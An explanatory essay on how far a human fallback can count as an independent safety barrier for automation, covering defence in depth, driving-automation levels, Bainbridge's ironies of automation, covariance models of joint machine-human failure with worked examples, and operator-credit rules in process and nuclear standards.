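# Human fallback for automation: how far a person can count as a separate safety barrier

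## What a human fallback is and how safety arguments count it

A human fallback is a person whose job is to take control, or make the decision, when an automated system fails or cannot continue. Examples include the driver of a partly automated car, a pilot using an autopilot, an operator in a refinery control room, and a support agent who responds when a robotaxi gets stuck. Anyone who argues that such a system is safe has to decide how much the person reduces the risk, usually by estimating the probability that the person will fail and multiplying it by the probability that the automation will fail.

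A demand is an occasion on which a system or a person has to act correctly. Suppose the automation fails once in 1,000 demands and the person fails once in 10. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 10,000 demands. Using a person who was probably already present as the fallback therefore makes failure ten times less likely.

The multiplication is valid only if the one in 10 is the person's conditional failure probability, which is their failure rate on the occasions when the automation has already failed. It is easy to use a different rate instead, such as how often a competent person slips at that kind of task on an ordinary day. Over a million demands, the automation in the example fails 1,000 times, and only the person's performance on those 1,000 matters. If those are the most confusing occasions in the million and the person misses half of them, the joint failure occurs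 once in 2,000 demands, five times as often as claimed, even though the person's overall failure rate could still be one in 10.

### Barriers and defence in depth

A barrier is a safeguard meant to stop an accident even if the other safeguards have failed. Defence in depth means placing several barriers one behind another, and nuclear engineers have worked it out in the most detail. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996): prevent abnormal operation, detect and control it, handle the accidents the designers planned for, limit more severe ones, and protect the public once radioactive material has escaped. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails.

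The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" and worried that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and also knock out the means of coping with it. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), by the group's successors, repeats the demand for "consecutive and independent levels of protection" and warns that small reactors on one site may share a control room and other safety equipment.

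Engineers rate a barrier by its probability of failure on demand, the share of the times it is needed that it fails. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016), an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, gave the standard approximation for equipment. It is the yearly rate of dangerous hidden faults multiplied by half the time between tests in years, because a hidden fault waits on average half the interval before a test reveals it. A valve that develops such a fault once in fifty years, and is tested every year, fails on about one demand in 100. For a person, Chambers used the human error probability instead, with a question mark after it. The question mark is fair because technicians can test a valve every year, but Chambers listed how to establish that an operator still performs as well as originally estimated as an open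 difficulty.

Chambers wrote about layer of protection analysis, in which process plants start with the frequency of a dangerous event and reduce that figure for each barrier against it. An operator counts as a barrier only under strict rules. The operator must be able to detect the problem, decide what to do and act, though many claims cover only detection. Documents must support the claim, and the barrier must be independent of all the others. Chambers said the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, would not count an operator who acts through equipment that belongs to another barrier, depends on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. Presumably many real operators fall into at least one of these three groups.

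Practice was looser than the rules. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites sent the regulator their analyses of how a storage tank might overflow. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these analyses in detail. Human factors dominated several of the figures in all seven. Some analysts had split an initiating event into components, given each its own error probability and assumed the components were independent, which could have made the event look unrealistically rare. The reviewers accepted what the documents said and did not check the sites, so they could identify weak reasoning but not measure actual failure rates.

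One of the seven shows how a barrier can look more separate on a diagram than it is. The site received kerosene and ethanol from ships. Operators watched the tank gauges and would shut down the transfer by hand if a level rose too high. An independent high-level alarm backed them up, with its own wiring to the control room and the jetty. The alarm did not close any valves, so jetty operators had to react to it and call the ship and the staff on site, who would then stop the pumps and shut the valves. Despite the independent wiring, both barriers depended on people at the same site acting by hand, possibly the same people. Sites of this kind later added an electromechanical final barrier.

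### Three arrangements for bringing the person in

A handover is the transfer of control, or of a decision, from the automation to a person. It can happen in three ways. The automation can issue a takeover request, which is an alert for the person to take control. It can fail without an alert, which is called a silent failure, and the person has to notice. Or it can keep control but send a question to a remote person and wait for the answer.

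Cars provide an example of each. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published by the engineering association SAE International and the standards body ISO, grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full) by who does what. Levels 2, 3 and 4 divide the work as follows.

| Level | Who must watch the road | Who must take over | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
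| 2 | The driver, constantly | The driver, immediately | Perhaps none |
| 3 | The system | The person in the driver's seat | A takeover request, after which the system keeps driving for at least several seconds |
| 4 | The system | The system, which brings the vehicle to a stable stop | The design does not depend on one |

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, explained in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that a Level 2 driver has to be ready to act "with or without notice". Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise do not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so the driver's attention is the only safeguard against a silent failure.

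At Level 3 the person may look elsewhere, but a public chart from SAE International (2021) states the remaining duty: "When the feature requests, you must drive." Wendling added that it makes no sense to pass control to a person in a time-critical situation, so the system has to manage such situations itself and hand over afterwards. The several seconds for which the system keeps driving are therefore part of the time budget, which runs from the start of a handover to the last moment when anyone can avoid the harm. The definition leaves open whether several seconds are enough for a given person in given traffic. Trouble can also come unannounced at Level 3. In one of the standard's examples, a tyre bursts and the person is expected to take over because the car suddenly handles badly.

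At Level 4 the system must reach a safe stop without help, but people can still be involved remotely. In Wendling's example, a vehicle is double-parked across the lane, and the automated car can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If a person in the operations centre steers the car round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and she classed the car as Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4.

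SAE International and ISO were explicit that the levels describe duties. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. So "Level 3" in a safety argument establishes who is supposed to respond to the alert. The argument needs another source for how often that person will respond in time.

### Bainbridge's argument about the person who is left

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why that number may be worse than a designer expects. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

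The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever a machine can do. The operator is left with the work that the designer could not think how to automate. This is "an arbitrary collection of tasks", assigned with little thought for whether one person can do them well. The main tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has only been watching may cause such swings and then struggle to tell whether they come from the fault or the corrections. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also develop a working understanding of a plant only by running it and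 seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

A person running a process has predictions and partly formed decisions about it, which take time to develop. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to act quickly after a handover has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information. This is probably the most troubling problem for a safety argument that relies on a takeover request allowing several seconds.

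Bainbridge argued that operators cannot keep an up-to-date picture of the process just by watching closely. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so the person has little time left to respond when they first see anything odd. If the computer makes decisions faster and with more variables than a person can follow, the person cannot check them in real time.

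When a takeover becomes necessary, something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither. Better automation worsens the skill problem because it leaves the operator fewer chances to practice. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A manufacturer that cuts the machine's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 cannot assume that the operator's failure rate will stay at one in 10.

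Bainbridge's five-page paper from 1983 contains no measured rate of failed takeovers, and some of the studies it cites found that automation can help the operator. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when controlling a single loop, but that an autopilot improved performance in a more complex cockpit simulator. Another study found that pilots facing an aircraft emergency reported more planning with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore help the same person it deskills, and judging its overall effect requires evidence about the particular task. In a 2017 article that reuses Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch nonetheless judged the problems unresolved after more than three decades. He also recalled an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better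 than people who monitored an automated one.

### Three sources of dependence

A machine and the person backing it up can fail together for three different reasons, and a safety argument that addresses one may not address the other two.

The same situations can be hard for both the automation and the human fallback, even if the person has never worked with automation before. Fog that blinds a camera also blinds the driver, and an unusual fault that defeats the control software is likely to puzzle the operator too. Other situations are hard mainly for the automation. A double-parked van stops an automated car but hardly troubles a human driver, and a fallback who sees mostly such cases may do better than their average.

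Bainbridge's contribution was to point out that the automation also changes the person. Someone who is out of practice and no longer has an up-to-date picture of the system would take over less well, even in a situation that an active operator would find routine.

Finally, both can rely on the same information, equipment or staff. Chambers's operator with the shared sensor is an example, because even an alert, well-trained operator cannot respond to a high level that the sensor never registered.

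Shared staff are easier to overlook, because on most days there are enough of them. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, where the robotaxi company Waymo runs a large fleet. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a confirmation request to remote staff first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledged that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a spike in requests, which led to a backlog and delays that added to the congestion. The company had set up the confirmation checks in its early deployment and was only then adapting them to the size of its fleet. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software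 failure in the cars.

Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time, so an unhurried person answering one question from a stationary car is close to the best case for a human fallback. During the blackout, everyone lost that time at once. A failure rate measured one car at a time would have missed this. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society made a similar point about the gridlock, noting that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to sort out if remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, which is needed to estimate the chance of a late answer.

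Stopping also caused harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars and at least 63 instances in which people had to retrieve vehicles by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

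## Calculating the chance that machine and person both fail

Shared difficulty is the easiest to quantify of the three sources of dependence between a machine and its human fallback. The method comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, engineers wanted to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. They hoped the versions would fail independently, so that they could multiply the failure rates to get the chance of all versions failing together.

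Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was too hopeful. Even teams that never spoke to each other would tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to program for than others. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson soon supported this. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, described the evidence against independence as overwhelming. Even so, when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single version, although some trios were worse than some single versions.

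### Where the covariance term comes from

A difficulty function gives the probability of failure for each kind of situation. For Eckhardt and Lee, who called it an intensity function, it was the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input x. Call it θ(x). If two teams work without contact, both of their programs fail on input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so:

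P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Two programs from the same kind of team fail together at least as often as the product of their failure rates, because the joint failure rate equals that product plus the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the two figures are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

The programs fail independently on any given input but not overall, because one program's failure is evidence about the input. If we know only that the first program failed, the input was probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely than usual to fail.

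Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the size of the effect with an invented program that has five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every version handles it. The other four are rare, and the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on them ranges from 10% to 70%. A single version fails on 0.58% of demands. Squaring this suggests that two versions would fail together on about 0.0034% of demands, but the true rate is 0.37%, which is 110 times higher. When one version fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

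A machine and a person are unlikely to fail on exactly the same things. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the result to two different difficulty functions, thinking of programming teams required to use different languages or methods. Littlewood and colleagues noted that the same mathematics describes different people making mistakes at the same task. It applies equally well to a machine with a human fallback.

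Let m(x) be the probability that the machine fails in situation x, h(x) the probability that the person fails in it, and p(x) the share of demands that are of this kind. Let M and H be the two average failure rates. If the machine's failure makes no difference to how the person performs in situation x, both fail there with probability m(x) × h(x). Over all situations:

P(both fail) = Σ p(x) m(x) h(x)

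The covariance of the two functions is the average product of their deviations from their own averages, Σ p(x) [m(x) − M] [h(x) − H]. Multiplying out the brackets leaves Σ p(x) m(x) h(x) − M × H. Rearranged, this is Littlewood and Miller's result:

P(both fail) = M × H + covariance of m and h

A safety argument that simply multiplies gets M × H, and the covariance term is the error in that figure. The term is positive if the situations that are worse than average for the machine tend to be worse than average for the person too. It is zero if even one of them fails equally often in every situation, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) pointed out for the two channels of a reactor protection system in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*. An assessor could therefore safely multiply if the person's only failures were random lapses, equally likely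 in every situation, however much the machine's failure rate varied, but it is hard to think of a real fallback like that.

### A worked example with two kinds of situation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of demands are ordinary and 1% are hard. The machine fails with probability 0.0001 on an ordinary demand and 0.09 on a hard one. The person fails with probability 0.01 on an ordinary demand and 0.4 on a hard one. These probabilities give the following counts over a million demands, where the third row is calculated as if the person had to deal with every demand.

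| | Ordinary | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Machine fails | 99 | 900 | 999 |
| Person fails | 9,900 | 4,000 | 13,900 |
| Both fail | 1 | 360 | 361 |

The average failure rates are about 0.001 for the machine and 0.0139 for the person. Their product is 0.000014, or 14 joint failures in a million demands. The true figure is 361 in a million, about 26 times as high. The covariance term accounts for the other 347.

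Once the machine has failed, the probability that the person also fails is 361 out of 999, or 36%. This is more than 25 times the person's average rate, because hard situations make up only 1% of demands but 90% of the machine's failures. Someone who relied on the average would conclude that the person cuts the machine's failures by a factor of 72, when the real factor is less than three.

The result changes if the rare 1% of situations are instead double-parked vans, which defeat the machine as often as before but which the person gets wrong only once in 1,000. The person now fails on 1.4% of the other demands, so both averages stay the same to within rounding. The product is still 0.000014, but the true joint probability is about 0.0000023, roughly a sixth of the product. The covariance is negative here, so multiplying the averages understates how much the person helps. The two cases have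 the same pair of averages, but their joint failure rates differ by a factor of nearly 160, which is a good reason not to accept averages alone.

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, described the extreme case of negative covariance. If in every situation at least one of the two never fails, they never fail together, even if each fails fairly often. Negative covariance is therefore worth designing for, but it is hard to rely on in a safety argument. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's experimental data and a negative one in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues called the negative result rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming such a correlation in a real application. They were writing about pairs of programs. A person and a machine probably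 differ more than two programs do, so a negative correlation may be easier to justify for a human fallback, but doing so would still require failure rates for both in each kind of situation.

### When the machine's output affects the person

The calculation so far is valid only if the person does equally well in a given situation whether or not the machine has failed. One reason to doubt this is Bainbridge's account of operators who lose their skill and their up-to-date picture of the process. Another is that people often see the machine's output before they decide.

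*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) presents a model in which a computer marks suspicious features on breast X-rays and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so the computer fails if it does not mark the features that indicate cancer, and the reader fails if they do not recall the patient.

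The makers of such aids intend readers to examine the films before looking at the computer's marks. If readers do this, a relevant feature goes unexamined only if both the reader and the computer miss it, and the covariance formula applies to that step. Strigini and colleagues abandoned this version of the model because readers may not follow the procedure, even if they think they do. They also could not separate noticing a feature from judging it, since readers may not do these as two distinct steps.

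For each class of cases, their replacement uses two probabilities that the reader fails, one for when the computer has failed and one for when it has succeeded. It makes no assumption about how the computer influences the reader. They illustrated it with invented numbers of a size they considered realistic.

| Class of case | Share in the field | Computer fails | Reader fails if computer failed | Reader fails if computer succeeded |
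|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Difficult | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The computer misses 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 10.4% of cancers. The computer and the reader both miss 0.063 × 0.18 + 0.041 × 0.90 = 4.8%, so the reader misses 46% of the cancers that the computer misses. For the cancers that the computer catches, the same calculation gives 16%. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Multiplying this by the computer's 10.4% would predict that both fail in 2.0% of cases, less than half the true 4.8%.

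Strigini and colleagues defined an index t(x) as the difference between the reader's two failure probabilities in class x. In the table it is 0.04 for easy cases and 0.5 for difficult ones. They called it an importance index because a large value seems to mean that the reader depends heavily on the computer in that class. If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the computer is.

But a large t(x) does not prove that the computer influenced anyone. Suppose the difficult class mixes two groups of cases. In the first, about 60% of the total, the sign of cancer is so faint that every reader misses it, and the computer misses it 61% of the time. In the second, no reader misses the cancer and the computer misses it 10% of the time. Within each group the reader's performance is independent of the computer's, so t(x) is zero in both. Across the whole class, the computer fails on 41% of the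 cases, and the reader fails on 90% of those and 40% of the others. These are the figures in the table, with a t(x) of 0.5. Strigini and colleagues suggested that "coherence index" would be a safer name for t(x), since it shows only that the two tend to succeed and fail together.

If the computer's misses mislead readers, a different procedure might reduce joint failures, such as hiding the marks until the reader has reached a view, but this would achieve nothing if the cases are simply hard for both. More detailed data on the cases could show which explanation is right, but Strigini and colleagues warned that the trials needed might be too large to run. A more direct test is to give the same cases to comparable readers, some with a correct output from the computer and some with a failed one.

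The index also does not measure how well people would do without a machine. Readers who had come to distrust the computer and ignored it would have a t(x) of zero, but its marks might still distract them. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a failure rate measured in people working unaided also holds for people working alongside a machine.

For a human fallback, h(x) in the formula for joint failure must therefore be the probability that the person fails in situation x given that the machine has failed there. In the worked example, suppose that people who have been relying on the machine fail in 60% rather than 40% of the hard situations where it fails. Joint failures then rise from 361 to 541 in a million, and the person's overall probability of failing when the machine has failed rises from 36% to 54%.

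### What happens when the machine improves

Developers usually find it easiest to improve automation in situations that occur often. Suppose that in the worked example they cut the machine's failure probability in ordinary situations by a factor of ten, to 0.00001, and change nothing in the hard ones. The machine now fails 910 times in a million demands, down from 999. Joint failures fall only from 361 to 360, because just one of them came from ordinary situations. The probability that the person fails when the machine has failed therefore rises from 36% to almost 40%.

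The person is as capable as before, but the machine now hands over fewer easy cases, so a larger share of the cases the person receives are hard. An assessor who multiplied the new machine's failure rate by the old 36% would expect about 329 joint failures, and would credit the system with an improvement it does not have.

A tenfold improvement in only the hard situations would cut joint failures from 361 to 37 and the conditional failure probability to about 20%. Strigini and colleagues found the same pattern in their X-ray example. Making the computer ten times better on easy cancers would lower the overall share of cancers that readers miss only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. Even a perfect computer could not bring the share below 16.6% unless the readers changed, because they also miss some of the cancers that the computer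 marks.

An update can also increase joint failures while making the machine more reliable overall. If developers eliminate every ordinary failure but let the failure probability in hard situations rise from 0.09 to 0.095, the machine fails 5% less often overall, but joint failures rise by 5%. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor program with its own laser sensor could apply the emergency brakes. They let successively trained versions of the network drive the same scenarios without the monitor, then replayed each run to see whether emergency braking in the last two seconds would have prevented the crash.

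They found that further training of the driving network could reduce the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, and that a training step could make the network safer but the car less safe. They concluded that it is "illusory" to test the two parts separately and multiply the results, because the monitor's success rate depends on which hazards the driving network fails to handle. The simulated network was at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it does in real vehicles. Still, the monitor was a fixed program, and a human in its place would add the problems of boredom and lack of practice.

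### Upper bounds when the difficulty functions are not fully known

Assessors will rarely have complete difficulty functions for both the machine and the person, but they can still use what they know to work out how high the joint failure rate could be.

If an assessor knows only the average failure rates of the machine and the person, the joint failure rate can be anything up to the smaller of the two, because in every joint failure both the machine and the person fail. In the worked example the limit is 0.001, the machine's own failure rate. The assessor therefore cannot rule out that the person prevents none of the machine's failures.

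The limit becomes much tighter if something is known about how the person's performance varies. Bishop and colleagues studied a reactor protection system in which one channel contained software, and only the software's average failure rate was known. The other channel was all hardware, and engineers had estimated its failure rate for each of fewer than 20 types of demand. To find the worst case, Bishop and colleagues used a method they called "bin-filling": they assigned as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of demand that was worst for the hardware, then as many of the rest as possible to the next worst, and so on.

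The same procedure works with the machine in place of the software and the person in place of the hardware. In the worked example, the machine fails on about 0.001 of demands, and these failures could all fall within the hard 1% of demands, where the person fails 40% of the time. The bound is therefore 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, slightly above the true 0.00036. If the machine failed on 2% of demands, its failures could cover all the hard demands and an equal number of ordinary ones, where the person fails 1% of the time, giving 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0041. This is probably the most useful of the bounds for a human fallback, since it requires only tests of the person in each kind of situation and a record of how often the machine fails overall.

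In *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, Bishop and Strigini (2014) worked out what an assessor can say about two programs with the same difficulty function. Let P be the average failure probability of either program, and θ(hi) and θ(lo) the highest and lowest values of the function. The last column of the table uses P = 0.01, θ(hi) = 0.04 and θ(lo) = 0.005.

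| What is known besides P | Upper bound on joint failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | P | 0.01 |
| θ(hi) | θ(hi) × P | 0.0004 |
| Only the ratio k = θ(hi) / θ(lo) | P² × (k + 1)² / 4k | 0.000253 |
| θ(hi) and θ(lo) | [θ(hi) + θ(lo)] × P − θ(hi) × θ(lo) | 0.00025 |

If the failures were independent, the chance that both machine and person fail would be 0.0001. The worst case is always a mix of only the easiest and hardest demands, because this spreads the difficulty as widely as possible for a given average. The formula with the ratio holds as long as P is no more than 2 / (k + 1).

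Bishop and Strigini pointed out that, oddly, a good bound requires the highest difficulty to be low but the lowest not to be too low. In a set of about 3,000 versions of a simple program, the difficulty ranged only from 0.10 to 0.23, so the joint failure rate could be at most 17% above the product. If the ratio of highest to lowest difficulty were 100, the joint rate could be more than 25 times the product. Automation that is almost flawless on an ordinary day but poor in fog has a ratio around that size or larger.

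The bound that uses the highest value also applies to a machine and a person, even though their difficulty functions differ. The probability that both fail cannot exceed the machine's average failure probability multiplied by the person's failure probability in their worst situation. The two bounds that involve the lowest value do not apply directly. Bishop and Strigini also conceded that nobody yet had a credible way to derive difficulty values for a specific safety application. They were writing about programs, whose faults are unknown by definition. People are easier to observe, because an experimenter can put many of them through the same hard situation and count how many fail.

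### Errors to look for in a claimed figure

The most common error is probably to measure the person's failure rate on a sample of everyday demands. In the worked example, a test of 200 randomly chosen demands would include about two hard ones on average, with a 13% chance of including none. The tester would then find a failure rate of around 1% and have no sign that the person fails in 36% of the cases where the machine fails. An assessor should ask which situations the test included and how their mix compares with the situations in which the machine fails.

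A test with too many hard cases, by contrast, overstates how often the person fails when the machine does. The X-ray example from Strigini and colleagues includes a trial profile in which 20% of the cancers are difficult, twice the share in the field. With that mix, the reader fails on 61% of the computer's misses instead of 46%. An analyst can correct for this by measuring each class of case separately and weighting the classes by how often they occur in use. The correction works only if people behave in the trial as they do at work. Fewer than 1% of the people who attend breast screening have cancer, and a trial has to include a far higher proportion to finish in reasonable time, so its readers may be more alert than on an ordinary day.

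Classes can also be too broad. Suppose the hard situations in the worked example are of two equally common types. In one, the machine fails with probability 0.17 and the person with probability 0.7; in the other, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1. The averages for hard situations are still 0.09 and 0.4, so a table with only two classes would look the same. But the true joint failure rate is 0.0006, not 0.00036, and the person fails in 60% of the cases where the machine has failed. The joint rate is also above the bin-filling bound of 0.0004, which Bishop and colleagues warned would be too optimistic if failure rates varied within a class. Littlewood and colleagues expected some positive covariance to remain within most classes. They proposed that a regulator treat the sum of the products over the classes as a claim limit, meaning that nobody may claim a lower joint failure rate.

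Something that affects both the machine and the person can link their failures even within one narrowly defined situation. Salako and Strigini analysed this for programming teams that receive the same faulty specification, and showed that it adds a further covariance to the joint failure probability for each demand. For a human fallback, the common influence could be a sensor that both rely on, as in Chambers's example. Dividing the situations into finer classes does not remove the link between failures unless one of the classes is "the sensor has failed".

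H is an average over people as well as situations. Littlewood and colleagues stressed that results about averages do not support strong claims about a particular system. Some of Knight and Leveson's trios did worse than single programs, even though the average trio did much better. If one operator covers most nights at a plant, the plant depends on that operator's failure rate. If the least experienced staff work at night, and the machine also fails more often then, the calculation should treat night as a separate class.

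## What figure standards and human reliability methods allow

Assessors without their own test data can take the person's failure probability from a standard or a handbook. The rules for process plants deal mainly with shared equipment, and the nuclear methods deal with one human error leading to another. Several other rules set a minimum time or a broad class instead of a probability.

### Credit for an operator who answers an alarm

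*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists 0.1 as the typical value for an operator's response to an alarm in a layer of protection analysis. It also lists 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, but someone answering an alarm during a plant upset is probably under stress.

*Control systems*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guidance on major hazard sites, starts from the same value, a 0.1 chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. HSE accepts that 0.01 may be achievable, but nothing better. Even that requires exceptional care over matters such as alarm management, instructions and training, which the company must monitor and review.

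If a company claims that the alarm and the operator together fail on fewer than one demand in ten, HSE treats them as a safety-related system. Stricter conditions then apply, which HSE takes from a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA):

- The alarm is independent of the process control system and of other alarms, unless it shares a system that is itself safety-related.
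- The operator has a written response to each alarm that is simple and never varies, and has trained in it.
- The alarm has the highest priority, looks different from other alarms and stays in view for as long as it is active.
- The company states how much work and what performance it expects of the operator, and verifies both.

EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition of the guide, but HSE's page on operator response still cites the third. The condition about workload probably does the most to prevent shared difficulty, because a serious fault can set off many alarms at once. HSE wants companies to prevent such overload even in the most severe conditions, so checking the workload only on a quiet shift is not enough to show that a company can do so.

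HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* counts the sensor, the alarm display, the operator and the equipment the operator uses as one function, so a claim also has to cover all of them. Suppose the equipment fails on 5% of demands and the operator on 10%. The function then fails on 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5% of demands, so the company cannot claim a failure probability of 0.1. To reach 0.1 with that equipment, the operator could fail on at most about 5% of demands.

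HSE mentions safety integrity levels 1 (a failure probability of 0.01 to 0.1) and 2 (0.001 to 0.01) for these alarms. If the operator alone fails at least once in 100 demands, the function as a whole cannot reach level 2, however good the equipment is.

HSE explicitly left open what reliability to assign to an operator, and warned that methods for estimating it need an expert and are prone to user error. The widely used failure probability of 0.1 is therefore a convention for a well-designed system, not a measurement of a particular control room. It is more relevant than an everyday slip rate because it describes people responding to an alarm. But the same figure applies to a stuck pump and to a fault in which three instruments disagree. If faults of the second kind are also the ones that defeat the automation, 0.1 is too low.

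### Independence from the control system

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety systems in process plants. Its second edition came out in 2016, and BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version, which includes the 2017 amendment. India adopted the first edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003).

The first edition limits how much engineers can rely on the ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day. Unless they have built it to the standard's own requirements, they can credit it with reducing risk only by a factor of less than ten. One reason, according to a note, is that part of the control system may also have started the dangerous event. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, said in a podcast that the second edition keeps this limit, allows at most two items from the control system in each accident scenario and requires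 them to be independent. Ed Marszal of Kenexis stressed that a "hot standby" controller, which takes over when the main one fails, does not count as redundancy.

As Chambers noted, HSE would not count an operator as a separate barrier if the operator depends on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm. The standard's explicit rule about operator alarms is narrower. In the first edition, it covers dangerous faults detected in the safety system. If an operator has to respond to the fault with a specific action, such as closing a valve, the alarm must be part of the safety system and independent of the ordinary control system. If the operator only has to call maintenance, the alarm may run on the ordinary control system, provided that staff test it properly.

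Other alarms come under a general duty to assess whether the protection layers could fail together or along with the control system. The assessment can be qualitative, but it must cover independence, diversity, physical separation and common causes. The text gives a physical example, in which whatever plugs the relief valves might also plug the sensors.

These rules work well for finding shared equipment, and they can also reveal shared staff if the analyst looks for them. A diagram of typical safeguards in the first edition shows the operator in three places: supervising normal operation, correcting problems after an alarm, and supervising again once an accident is under way. On a night shift, all three could be the same person. The rules do little about difficulties that safeguards share, since the operator may not understand the situation even when the alarm is fully independent.

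### The five levels of dependence in THERP

Nuclear engineers can use the *Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction* (THERP) to adjust a person's failure probability for dependence. THERP comes from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, drafted in 1980 and finalized in 1983.

Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) illustrates the problem with two neighbouring valves that an operator has to reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the operator forgets to reopen a given valve once in 100 times. If the two errors were independent, the system would fail once in 10,000 times. But if forgetting one valve means forgetting the other, it fails once in 100 times.

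Most real cases lie between these extremes, so THERP has three levels in between. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, showed that all five levels are versions of one formula. Let k be the base probability, meaning the chance that the second action fails if nothing links it to the first. Let a be the degree of dependence. Then:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

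The second action is certain to fail in a fraction *a* of cases and fails at its usual rate in the rest.

| Level | Degree of dependence | THERP equation | k = 0.01 | k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | k | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | 5% | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.144 |
| High | 50% | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

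The last two columns show that the choice of dependence level matters far more than the base probability. At moderate dependence, a person who is ten times more reliable fails 14.4% of the time instead of 15%. Choosing the level carefully therefore improves the estimate more than refining k.

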